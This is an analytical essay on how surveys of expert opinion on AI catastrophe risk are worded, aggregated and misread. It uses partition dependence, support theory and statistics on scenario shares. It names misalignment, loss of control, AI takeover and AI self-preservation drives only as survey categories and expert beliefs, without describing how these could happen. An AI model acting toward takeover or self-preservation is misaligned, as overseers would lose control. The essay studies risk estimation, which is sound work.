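Letting experts rate only their own subjects can make the ratings better informed, but it can also bias them. Someone who studies environmental harm knows more about data centres than a bioweapons specialist does, but may have entered the field because the subject already worried them. If this raised every rating by the same amount, the ranking would not change. The researchers can't test whether it did, because the 34 people who rated environmental harm and the 125 who rated misalignment are mostly different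 people.

For one question, every expert on the panel saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%, and power centralization second, with 24%, so both were near the top whichever way the researchers asked. Competitive dynamics, which tied for the highest average severity, wasn't among the five most common choices. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity.

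Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own expertise may come to mind more easily, or that experts care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well. For competition, the limit of three choices may also matter. An expert who worries about a race because it could lead to a cyberattack or an AI takeover may choose those outcomes and leave out the race, whereas separate ratings would let them give all three a high figure. The change in competition's position could come from the different group of people, the different question, or both.

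## How the list of options changes the answers

In the Delphi study, competition between AI developers ranked lower when the question changed. Psychologists have studied shifts like this since the 1970s, mostly with questions about cars, illnesses and the weather, and have found that the way a list divides up the possibilities changes the probability people give each one. Respondents to the 2020 survey divided 100% among six options, which is much the same task as the people in those experiments had.

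### Causes missing from the list

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published the best-known experiments in 1978. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system can fail, for a car that won't start. Its branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants estimated how often each branch would be the cause.

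Students who saw the whole tree of reasons a car might fail put 7.8% on "all other problems" and a total of 39% on the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Another group saw a tree without those three branches. Cars still failed for the same reasons, so this group should have put 46.8% on "all other problems". It put only 14% there and spread most of the missing probability over the remaining branches. For example, it gave the battery 43.2%, compared with 26.4% in the first group.

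| Participants and missing branches | "All other problems" on the full tree | What it should have become | What it became |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; no starting system, ignition or vandalism | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students; no battery, fuel system or engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Car mechanics; no starting system, ignition or vandalism | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics did better than the students but still mostly overlooked what the diagram left out. They moved 41% of the missing probability to "all other problems", compared with 16% and 28% in the two student groups.

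Part of this effect may be reasonable. Hirt and Castellan argued in 1988 that participants were partly redefining the remaining branches. Someone given no branch for the starting system might count a faulty starter under the battery, since the car is silent in both cases. Similarly, a respondent in the 2020 survey could have put a collapse of automated infrastructure under Christiano's Part 1 because no option mentioned it. So a missing option can change how people sort catastrophes as well as how likely they think those catastrophes are.

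### Support theory

Fischhoff and his colleagues also found that people gave a branch more in total when the tree showed it as two separate branches. In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such effects, which they called support theory:

judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. Support belongs to a description, so two descriptions of the same event can have different support. If A consists of two parts that can't both happen, A₁ and A₂, then:

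s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

In other words, naming the parts of a possibility can make it seem more likely. Tversky and Koehler called this unpacking.

In one of their studies, Stanford students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to various causes. One group put natural causes at 58%. Another group gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. The estimate for unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53% when the question split them into accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes. Accidents alone got 32%, as much as the first group gave to all unnatural causes.

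The same arithmetic applies to AI catastrophes. Suppose a respondent's support for "misalignment" is 4 and her support for everything else is 6, so she gives misalignment 40%. If the survey instead describes three misalignment scenarios, each with a support of 2, her total for misalignment becomes 6 ÷ (6 + 6) = 50%. She has learned nothing new about AI, but the descriptions may have reminded her of dangers she had forgotten, so it is hard to say which answer is better.

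Unpacking a category into examples doesn't always raise people's estimate of its probability. Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people thought death from disease less likely when the question mentioned only unusual examples, such as cirrhosis. A survey that illustrated "misuse" with one far-fetched plot might therefore lower the share of risk that experts assign to misuse.

### The pull towards equal shares

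Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich (2003) showed that a list of options can change people's answers without reminding them of anything. They asked about the chance that Sunday would be the hottest day of the coming week. One wording suggested two possibilities, Sunday or the rest of the week, and the other suggested seven, one for each day. The first wording produced higher estimates, even though everyone knows that a week has seven days.

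Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) explained such results by supposing that people start by giving each of *n* possibilities a probability of 1/*n*, then adjust too little for what they know. The result is partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the question partitions the possibilities. A simple version, which leaves out the odds that the published models work with, is:

answer = *k* × 1/*n* + (1 − *k*) × belief

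The number *k* is the strength of the pull, from 0 (no pull) to 1 (the respondent divides the total equally among the options). A respondent with a *k* of 0.2 who believes that an event has a 5% chance answers about 7% if the event is one of six options, and 14% if the only options are "happens" and "doesn't happen".

The pull toward an equal share matters most for unlikely events, since they are furthest from it. In the Delphi study, where experts split 100 points among five levels of severity, an equal share for the catastrophic level is 20%. With the same *k* of 0.2, an expert who believed the chance of catastrophe was 2% would report more than 5%.

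### Whether expertise helps

Experts show these effects too, though less strongly. In a 1995 study by Redelmeier and colleagues, doctors read about a patient with abdominal pain. Those given two possible diagnoses and "none of the above" put 50% on "none of the above". Others were given a longer list that named three more diagnoses. They put a total of 69% on those three and "none of the above", which together covered the same cases as "none of the above" on the shorter list.

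Fox and Clemen found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased. But even leading decision analysts, whose work includes asking people for probabilities, showed the bias. In 2006, See, Fox and Rottenstreich showed participants coloured shapes that appeared with varying frequencies, then asked them to estimate those frequencies. The estimates fell between the true frequency and an equal share, and participants who felt confident about what they had learned were generally closer to the true frequency.

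The effect also persists when people have money at stake. Sonnemann and colleagues (2013) ran experimental markets in which people traded on the outcomes of basketball and football matches, and prices for the same outcomes depended on how the market grouped them. They found similar patterns in existing markets for economic statistics and horse races.

Experts on AI catastrophe are in a worse position than the mechanics and doctors, who had learned from many broken cars and sick patients which causes were common. No one has seen an AI catastrophe of the kind these surveys describe. Respondents to the 2020 survey also had little confidence in their estimates, and people that unsure should be especially easy to influence with a list of options.

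Large samples of AI researchers have shown similar sensitivity on other questions. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the chance that they could do every *occupation* didn't reach 50% until 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much. One possibility they raise is that respondents to the question about occupations changed their general expectations after first considering specific jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver.

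### Six options in the 2020 survey

If every respondent in the 2020 survey had divided 100% equally among the six options, each option would have received 16.7%. The five named scenarios had means between 15% and 18%. Three of the options were misalignment scenarios, so an equal division would have given misalignment 50%, the same as the median total that respondents gave it.

A different list of options would have produced a different result. The table shows what misalignment's share would have been, with equal shares for every option, if the survey had merged its three misalignment options or had kept them and added three of the themes Martin found under "other".

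| List of options | Misalignment's share under an equal division |
|---|---|
| The 2020 list: three misalignment scenarios, war, misuse, other | 3 of 6, or 50% |
| Misalignment, war, misuse, other | 1 of 4, or 25% |
| The 2020 list plus fragile infrastructure, eroding institutions and a permanent bad order | 3 of 9, or 33% |

This effect would only partly sway real respondents. In the simple formula, the difference between the first two lists is 25*k* percentage points, whatever the respondent believes. Merging the three misalignment scenarios lowers misalignment's share by 5 points if *k* is 0.2 and by 12.5 points if *k* is 0.5.

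The match between the median and an equal division doesn't prove that the list distorted the answers. A respondent who believed that misalignment accounted for half the risk would answer 50% on the six-option list however strong the pull toward an equal division, because an equal division also gives 50%. But many other beliefs could produce nearly the same answer. With a *k* of 0.8, someone who believed the share was 40% would give about 48%, and might round it to 50%.

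The spread of individual answers is evidence that the list of options did not pull them strongly towards the same point. If the list alone had determined the answers, all 75 respondents would have answered similarly, but every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. A weaker pull would still have hidden some of the disagreement.

The list also doesn't easily explain the result for "other". In the fault-tree experiments, people neglected what the list left out, but the 2020 respondents gave "other" more than any named scenario, with a median of 20%, which was also above an equal share. Their job was to think of ways AI could go wrong, and many evidently had something specific in mind. The rule against rating scenarios they had thought about for less than an hour probably raised the figure too.

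Even a high figure for "other" can be too low. Support theory predicts that experts would have given fragile infrastructure, eroding institutions and a permanent bad order a larger total share if the survey had listed them as three separate options instead of grouping them under "other" with no description. Most of these are structural scenarios, so the survey may have understated the structural share for this reason as well as through its assignment rules. Nobody seems to have tested this by randomly splitting a group of AI experts in two and listing the same scenarios differently for each half.

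### A narrower question with higher answers

The AI Impacts survey of October 2023 comes closest to such an experiment. Its 2,778 respondents had all recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues published the full results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the researchers assigned the three versions of the extinction question at random.

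The versions differed in the cause or the period:

| Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Respondents gave lower answers when the question was limited to the next 100 years, as they should. But they gave higher answers when it covered only catastrophes caused by losing control of AI, although any such catastrophe would seem to be caused by AI advances too. As a result, dividing the mean answer for loss of control by the mean for AI advances in general, to get misalignment's share of the total risk, gives an impossible 120%, or 200% if medians are used.

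The gap between the medians makes the answers to the two questions look more different than they were. Most people answer such questions with round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of the respondents give 10% or more. The share giving 10% or more was 47% for the general question, which had a median of 5%, and 51% for the question about loss of control, which had a median of 10%.

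The difference between the means is still unlikely to be chance. Judging from the published spread of the answers, a gap of 3.2 points would occur in fewer than one in a hundred surveys if the two groups really had the same average. The much smaller 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%. Skipped questions can't explain the gap, because at least 95% of respondents answered one of the versions.

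Each respondent saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The question is why similar groups of people gave a higher probability to what looks like the narrower event.

Respondents may have understood the cause differently. "Human inability to control" could include governments failing to control what people do with AI, which would bring in most misuse and much of the structural risk, making the second question about as broad as the first. For the second question to be *broader*, some respondents must also have read the first narrowly, perhaps counting only catastrophes that new AI technology causes directly. A respondent who expects a war after governments lose control of automated weapons might then count it under the second question but hesitate to count it under the first.

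Some respondents may also have taken the second question to mean "if people can't control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?" Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that people lose control of AI, and that extinction or disempowerment would follow in half of those cases. Her answer to the question as written would be 10%, but she would answer 50% if she took the loss of control for granted. A few such misreadings would be enough to move the mean by three points. Before the surveys, AI Impacts had people think aloud while answering the questions, which should have reduced misreadings but can't rule out rare ones.

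A third explanation follows from support theory. The general question leaves respondents to imagine how AI might end humanity, while the other question gives them one way, loss of control. In 1982, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group to estimate the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the following year. They asked another group for the probability that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, even though the first event includes the second. The earthquake made the flood easier to imagine, and naming loss of control may do the same for extinction.

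That doesn't necessarily make the higher figure the worse one. Someone may underestimate the risk of extinction because they can't think of a way for AI to cause it. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part in the survey and later regretted it, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey speculated about human extinction without specifying a mechanism. But the version of the question that comes closest to specifying one produced the highest answers, so more detail about causes might not have lowered respondents' estimates.

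### The same researchers, given five outcomes

All respondents also received a question about the long-run impact of machines that outperform people at every task. They divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general extinction question, but the median was 5% for both.

Partition dependence predicts a gap like this. "Extremely bad" is one of five outcomes, so its equal share is 20%. The extinction question offers only yes and no, so the equal share is 50%. In the simple formula, an average belief of 5.5% and a *k* of 0.24 would produce both means.

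The 2022 results fit less well. The same two questions had means of 14% and 15.7% that year, which implies that the list of options had a much smaller effect. Only 149 people answered the extinction question in 2022, so some of the difference between the years may be chance. The questions also differ in more than their format. A respondent who expects AI to leave people alive, comfortable and powerless could call that "on balance bad" in one question and count it as disempowerment in the other. Only the five-outcome question asks respondents to assume that such machines will exist, which should have raised its answers instead of lowering them.

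Offering a list of numbers can also shift answers. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people attending a talk at Harvard the general extinction question, but had them choose from seven ranges instead of typing a number. Before the talk, the median answer was the middle range, 40–60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in 2023. Much of that gap must come from the audience, who had chosen to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares had also told them to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference. They list the ranges among several possible reasons for the gap, but the data can't show how much each contributed.

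### Concern about eleven scenarios

The 2023 survey also had a list of eleven AI scenarios, and 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. They could choose no concern, a little, substantial or extreme concern. The most worrying scenarios, by the percentage who chose "substantial" or "extreme", were:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
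| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

These ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so adding a scenario to the list doesn't automatically lower the others. They measure concern rather than shares of catastrophe risk, and Grace and colleagues point out that respondents may have been concerned about a scenario because it was likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. For example, someone could rate false information "extreme" because it is already common, without thinking that it might end civilisation.

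Two of the eleven scenarios involve misalignment. In one, a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe, and in the other, AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce people's role in making decisions. They ranked seventh and tenth by extreme concern, behind bias and inequality. This doesn't conflict with the 2020 result, because the 2020 respondents worked on AI safety and had to suppose that a catastrophe had already happened, while the 2023 respondents were a much broader group of researchers who could express concern about everyday harms.

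Respondents could add a scenario of their own, but only 115 (about 9%) did. Three quarters of those rated their scenario a substantial or extreme concern. In the 2020 survey, "other" had the highest median, but there it was a listed option and respondents' answers had to add up to a set total. Counting how many respondents add a scenario would probably make the risk outside a list look very small, whatever respondents believed.

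### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited replied, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since these companies now publish less at the venues the survey sampled from.

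The median for the general extinction question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so the doubling doesn't show that researchers became twice as worried within about a year. As in the comparison between the two versions in 2023, a small change in the proportion who answered 10% or more was enough to move the median from one round number to the next. Across all three versions, that proportion was 51%, up from about 47% in 2023.

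The narrower question, about loss of control, may again have produced relatively high answers. The mean of all answers to the three versions was 18.2%, almost the same as for the general question alone. If AI Impacts gave the general question to about half of the respondents and each of the others to about a quarter, as it did in 2023, the means for the other two versions must average about 18.1%. The 100-year version should have a mean no higher than the general one, so the mean for loss of control should be about 18% or more, give or take a point or two for chance.

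If respondents had treated loss of control as only one of several ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, their mean estimate for it should have been clearly below 18.3%. Either they think nearly all of the risk comes from losing control, or they give about the same number to any question about AI and extinction, regardless of the cause mentioned.

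## From individual answers to a group figure

A mean of 18% for loss of control doesn't show which of those two explanations fits any particular researcher. A row of scenario shares leaves out even more about individual answers. In the 2020 survey, a respondent who answered every line gave a set of six related numbers, and the summary replaced up to 75 such sets with one median for each option.

### Medians, means and their totals

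The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. For shares, the two can differ widely, as a hypothetical panel of three people shows.

| | Misalignment | Misuse | Structural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Ben | 10 | 80 | 10 | 100 |
| Chloe | 10 | 10 | 80 | 100 |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
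| Mean | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100 |

Adding medians to get the share of a broader category is just as unreliable. Misuse and structural causes each have a median of 10%, which adds up to 20%, but Ben and Chloe both gave 90% to the two together, so the median for the combined category is 90%.

The same thing happened to a lesser extent in the 2020 survey. Its six medians add up to less than 100%, and the three for misalignment add up to well under 50%, the median of respondents' totals for those three scenarios. Both gaps arise because most respondents gave any one scenario a low figure, a minority gave it a high one, and the median is unaffected by how high. Rescaling the six medians to add up to 100% would give the misalignment scenarios a combined 40% to 48%, which is closer but still too low.

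Means avoid this problem if everyone answers every option, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The one-hour rule in the 2020 survey allowed gaps, so the mean for war comes only from people who had thought about war. Dropping everyone with a gap would bring the total back to 100%, but would leave only the people who had studied every scenario. Filling each gap with an equal share would assign estimates to people who had declined to give any.

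Another advantage of the mean for shares is that no answer can exceed 100%, so a single extreme respondent among 75 can move it by little more than one percentage point.

### The same average from different panels

A mean of about 17% for each of six options could come from people who all have no idea which scenario is most likely, or from people who are each certain of a different one. A reader needs measures of spread to tell these apart. The mean absolute deviation is the average distance of an answer from the mean. The interquartile range is the distance between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the list, ranked from lowest to highest.

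| Panel | Mean per option | Mean absolute deviation | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone divides 100% equally | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Six equal camps, each certain of a different option | 16.7 | 27.8 | 0 |
| Two equal camps, each dividing 100% equally among three options the other rules out | 16.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| The 2020 survey | 15–25 | 9–18 | 15–31 |

Many of the 2020 respondents gave the options intermediate probabilities, since the interquartile ranges were 15 points or more. If the panel had split into six equal camps, each certain of one option, five people in six would have given any one option 0%, and both quartiles would have been zero. The respondents were clearly not all undecided in the same way either, because identical answers would also have produced interquartile ranges of zero.

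The panel with two broad camps is harder to rule out, because its figures are close to the real ones. If one camp expected misaligned AI and the other expected war, misuse or something else, anyone who gave a high probability to one misalignment scenario would do the same for the other two, and the correlations between the three would be close to 1. But the correlations that Clarke posted under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* were weak. Even without camps, the correlations would not all be zero, because each point given to one option has to come from another. If the answers for all six options varied by the same amount, the average correlation would be −0.2.

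The respondents' backgrounds explain little of the spread. From the graphs, Astral Codex Ten estimated a gap of about 5 points between policy people and technical people, whereas the average deviation for "Superintelligence" was 13 points. So the evidence best fits 75 people with individual leanings, few of whom were certain.

It is less clear how much of the spread is settled disagreement, because people who are unsure may also give scattered numbers, and might give different ones a week later. For forecasts about AI progress, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts each made up about half of the total variation. The 2020 survey collected only one number per scenario and a general rating of confidence, so its spread can't be divided this way.

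### When respondents disagree about the total

Camps are much easier to find when people are asked how likely a catastrophe is at all. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" group put it at 0.12%. The midpoint, about 10%, is half the concerned group's figure and more than 80 times the skeptical group's.

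This matters for shares too. Suppose a concerned expert assigns 80% of her 20% risk to misalignment, and a sceptic assigns 10% of his 0.12%. The mean of their shares is 45%. Averaging their probabilities first gives 8% for a misalignment catastrophe and 10.1% for any AI catastrophe, so misalignment's share is about 80%.

Both calculations are reasonable. Averaging the shares gives each person an equal say about what a catastrophe would look like. Averaging the probabilities gives each person an equal say about how likely each scenario is. If a catastrophe did happen, that would be strong evidence that the concerned expert had understood the world better, so her view of what kind it was should count for more. Totals in the 2020 survey ranged from 0.1% to 100%, so the choice could matter a good deal there. The survey's medians count every respondent equally.

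In the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, dividing one group median by the other gave the same AI share of risk under rapid progress as taking the median of individual shares. Between May and June 2026, the institute asked experts for the chance that more than 10% of humanity would die within a five-year period, from AI and from any cause. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that if AI progresses rapidly, the median expert puts these chances at 10% and 15% by 2100, which makes AI's share 67%. The median of the shares calculated separately for each respondent was also 67%. With slow progress, the median share was about 30%.

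### Agreement that looks like disagreement

Some of the spread between respondents may come from how they classify mixed cases rather than from disagreement about AI. Suppose 75 people all agree with the respondent who imagined 100 catastrophes, but 38 assign mixed cases to the proximate cause and 37 to the earliest cause. For misalignment, the first group would answer 65% and the second 20%.

The mean is about 43%. Nobody gave that answer, although someone who split every mixed case equally would give nearly the same figure. The mean absolute deviation is 22 points, larger than for any option in the 2020 survey, so a reader would reasonably conclude that the experts were deeply divided. The median is 65%, but if one person switches rules, it drops to 20% and the median for structural causes rises from 0% to 45%.

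Explanations from the institute's panel suggest that something like this happens with real respondents. Those who gave AI a large share of catastrophic risk argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Those who gave it a smaller share treated the main other routes as substantial risks in their own right. Two forecasters could expect the same engineered pandemic, designed with some help from AI, and only one of them might count it as an AI catastrophe. But some of the difference must come from different expectations about the world, since people also disagree about how much AI would contribute to such a pandemic.

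Evidence from public debate points towards real disagreement, at least on whether AI threatens humanity. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, and looked for the premises on which opposing arguments clashed. On existential risk, the clashes were mostly over forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Definitions mattered more in the debate about AI companionship, where guests differed over what counts as a genuine human connection.

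That finding is only indirect evidence about scenario shares, because two people can argue about whether AI will kill everyone without deciding whether to attribute the deaths to a race between companies or to the misaligned system. The guests also left about 40% of their definitions unstated, so the language models had to infer them.

### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about the beliefs behind their views on risk, asking them to rate their agreement with nine statements on a scale of 1 to 5. The beliefs tended to cluster into two views. In the first, which he calls "AI as controllable tool", future systems will have no goals of their own, people can switch them off if they misbehave, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", advanced systems will develop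 drives to preserve themselves and gain control, and researchers should worry about catastrophe.

The statement that catastrophic risks are overstated got an average rating of 3.13, almost exactly neutral. But the average was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. There were probably only seven safety researchers, since all nine of their averages are multiples of one seventh. Most of these researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

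Experts' beliefs can be correlated without the experts falling into two camps. Taller people tend to weigh more, but most people are neither tall and heavy nor short and light. Field drew a link between two statements when their correlation reached 0.25, which is compatible with most experts being somewhere in the middle.

He suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. It may also be that people who already worry about AI risk read more about it. Reading a short article on AI risk changed participants' answers little, which fits the second explanation slightly better, though one article is a weak test.

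Field didn't ask anyone to divide a catastrophe among scenarios, but a respondent who believes that AI will never have goals would have to give misalignment very little and put most of the 100% on misuse, war or structural causes. One participant wrote that the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI "and not slow structural harms to society that accumulate". Another was more worried about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". In a survey that included both kinds of expert, misalignment's share would depend heavily on how many of each took part. The 2020 survey probably reached few people who saw AI as merely a tool, which may be one reason it found no broad camps.

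### Who is asked

The choice of whom to invite can change a group figure more than any method of averaging. Conference authors gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, while the Harvard audience of Kestin and Soares gave 40–60%. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Their median was 25% by 2100, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

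One average in that survey also combines groups with opposing views. Respondents rated, on a scale from −2 to +2, whether people working on existential risk should put less or more effort into the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI. The average was −0.14, or almost no change. Those who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards more effort, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more effort on people using AI to seize power, which would count as misuse on most lists.

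A critic in the comments objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared a set of ideas, had them read memos promoting those ideas, and then reported their agreement as the view of the field's leaders. He guessed that the guests represented about 30% of the thinking in the field. An organiser accepted that the event selected for a certain outlook, but thought that many guests had answered before reading the memos.

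Conference authors come closer to a neutral sample. AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach at six venues, described the survey only as about "the future of AI progress", and paid people to take part. Only 15% replied in 2023, but some checks are reassuring. Respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as everyone else. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of those invited, which limits the effect on the results. These checks cover only the total probability, because respondents didn't divide it among scenarios.

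The Delphi study has no such list for its self-nominated specialists, so the response rate can't be calculated for the panel as a whole. In the 2020 survey, 56% replied, which is high, but answers from the 60 people who didn't reply could still have changed the median. If all 60 had given "Superintelligence" a lower probability than anyone who replied, the median for all 135 would be the eighth-lowest of the 75 answers, which is 5% or less. If all 60 had given it a higher probability than anyone who replied, the median would be 20% or higher. Such a one-sided pattern is unlikely, but the published figures don't rule out a milder version.

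### What to publish, and what to infer without it

The most useful thing a survey can publish is each person's full set of answers, without names. Bensinger shared an anonymised spreadsheet of responses in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, so readers can see that one respondent gave 98% and 96% to two overlapping causes. Saeri and colleagues also put data from the Delphi study online.

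Carlier, Clarke and Schuett couldn't publish the raw answers, because they had promised respondents that only the three of them would see them. The promise was reasonable, since colleagues might have recognised one another in a field of 135 people. Other surveys can ask respondents in advance for permission to publish their answers, and leave out their employers. A survey that can't publish raw answers can still give the number of people who answered each option, the quartiles and mean for each, and the median of respondents' totals for any options that readers are likely to add together.

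A scenario's mean and mean absolute deviation limit how many respondents can have given it a high probability. For "Superintelligence", the mean was between 15% and 18%, and the mean absolute deviation was 13 points. Distances above and below a mean balance, so the answers above it account for half of the deviation, or 6.5 points when averaged over all respondents. An answer of 70% is at least 52 points above the mean. Dividing 6.5 by 52 shows that at most one respondent in eight can have given "Superintelligence" 70% or more. At least one did, so the total was between one and about nine.

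Readers can't recover the rules respondents used to assign catastrophes to scenarios, even from a complete spreadsheet of answers. A respondent who gives misalignment 65% would enter the same numbers whether she thinks competition is harmless or an underlying cause of half of those catastrophes.

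## What a share can be used for, and better questions

A proximate-cause share of 65% for misalignment is enough for someone who wants to know how often a misaligned system would do the final damage in an AI catastrophe. A diplomat considering a treaty to slow the race between AI companies also needs to know how many of those catastrophes would depend on the race.

### From a share to an absolute risk

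Multiplying a scenario's share by the total probability of an AI catastrophe gives the probability of that scenario. This is sound when both numbers come from the same people and concern the same event over the same period. Readers often have a share from one survey and a total from another, and the result depends heavily on which total they use. The table shows the 50% that the typical respondent in 2020 gave to the three misalignment scenarios, multiplied by the totals from four groups.

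| Group | Event | Median total | Half of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety researchers, 2020 | Existential catastrophe, no date | About 10% | 5% |
| AI conference authors, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, no date | 5% | 2.5% |
| Guests at a summit on existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 12.5% |
| US national security professionals, 2026 | At least 10 million deaths by 2050 | Under 5% | Under 2.5% |

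Only the first row combines a share and a total from the same people. The two numbers in the last row describe different kinds of events, since a count of deaths leaves out a takeover that kills no one.

If two events have the same total, a reader may not notice that a share belongs to one and the total to the other. The respondent who expected small disasters from misuse and large ones from misalignment had a total of 5% for each event, but misuse's share was 80% for a million deaths and 20% for extinction or disempowerment. Someone who multiplied the 80% by her total for extinction or disempowerment would conclude that she saw a 4% chance of that outcome through misuse, when her own figure was 1%.

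The same error occurs when the share and the total cover different periods. A respondent might think misuse is the main danger until 2050 and misalignment afterwards. For the years to 2050 he gives misuse 3% and misalignment 1%, and with no end date he gives them 4% and 12%. Misuse's share with no end date is 25%. Multiplying that by his 4% total for the years to 2050 gives 1%, a third of the 3% he actually gave misuse for that period.

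Multiplying a group's mean share by its mean total probability of catastrophe can give the wrong answer, because the people who expect a catastrophe may also have different views from the rest of the group about which kind it would be. For the concerned expert and the sceptic, that product is 4.5%, but the average of their own probabilities for a misalignment catastrophe is 8%. Researchers can avoid this error by asking each respondent for both numbers and multiplying them before averaging.

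The last row of the table comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, reported in full in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). The survey covers two events that are easy to confuse. The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But only 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths by 2050, so the median for that event must be under 5%. Dividing the first median by the second to find the share of catastrophe risk that comes from loss of control would give more than 600%. Many respondents must think that people could lose control of AI without millions of deaths.

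The 33% is the median of the probabilities respondents gave, but the press release from the Institute for Security and Technology presents it as the proportion of respondents who expected AI to escape human control.

Comparing a risk with a limit also requires an absolute figure. Among the national security professionals who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. A scenario's share of the risk can't support that comparison, because misuse could account for 90% of a risk too small to worry about.

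### What removing a cause would prevent

In the example with 100 catastrophes, removing competitive pressure would prevent 45 of them, even though its proximate-cause share is 0%. If the total risk were 10%, removing that pressure would lower it to 5.5%, but a reader relying on the share would expect no change.

| Cause or causes removed | Catastrophes prevented |
|---|---|
| Misalignment | 65 |
| Competitive pressure | 45 |
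| Misuse | 25 |
| War | 25 |
| Misalignment and misuse | 90 |
| Misalignment and competitive pressure | 80 |
| Misalignment and war | 75 |

Misalignment and competitive pressure come to 65 + 45 = 110, but removing both prevents only 80, because 30 catastrophes needed both.

This changes which cause to work on next as well as the total. If nothing else changes, competitive pressure is the second most valuable cause to remove. Once misalignment is gone, though, removing competitive pressure prevents only 15 more catastrophes, while stopping misuse prevents 25 more. People who are sure that somebody else will solve misalignment should therefore work on misuse, even though stopping misuse alone prevents fewer catastrophes than removing competitive pressure alone.

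Real policies usually weaken a cause without removing it. Suppose better training prevents half of the catastrophes that need misalignment, and a treaty independently prevents half of those that need competition. Separately they would prevent 32.5 and 22.5 catastrophes. Together they would prevent 47.5, because a quarter of the 30 catastrophes that need both causes would be prevented by either measure alone. That overlap is 7.5, much smaller than the overlap of 30 if both causes were removed.

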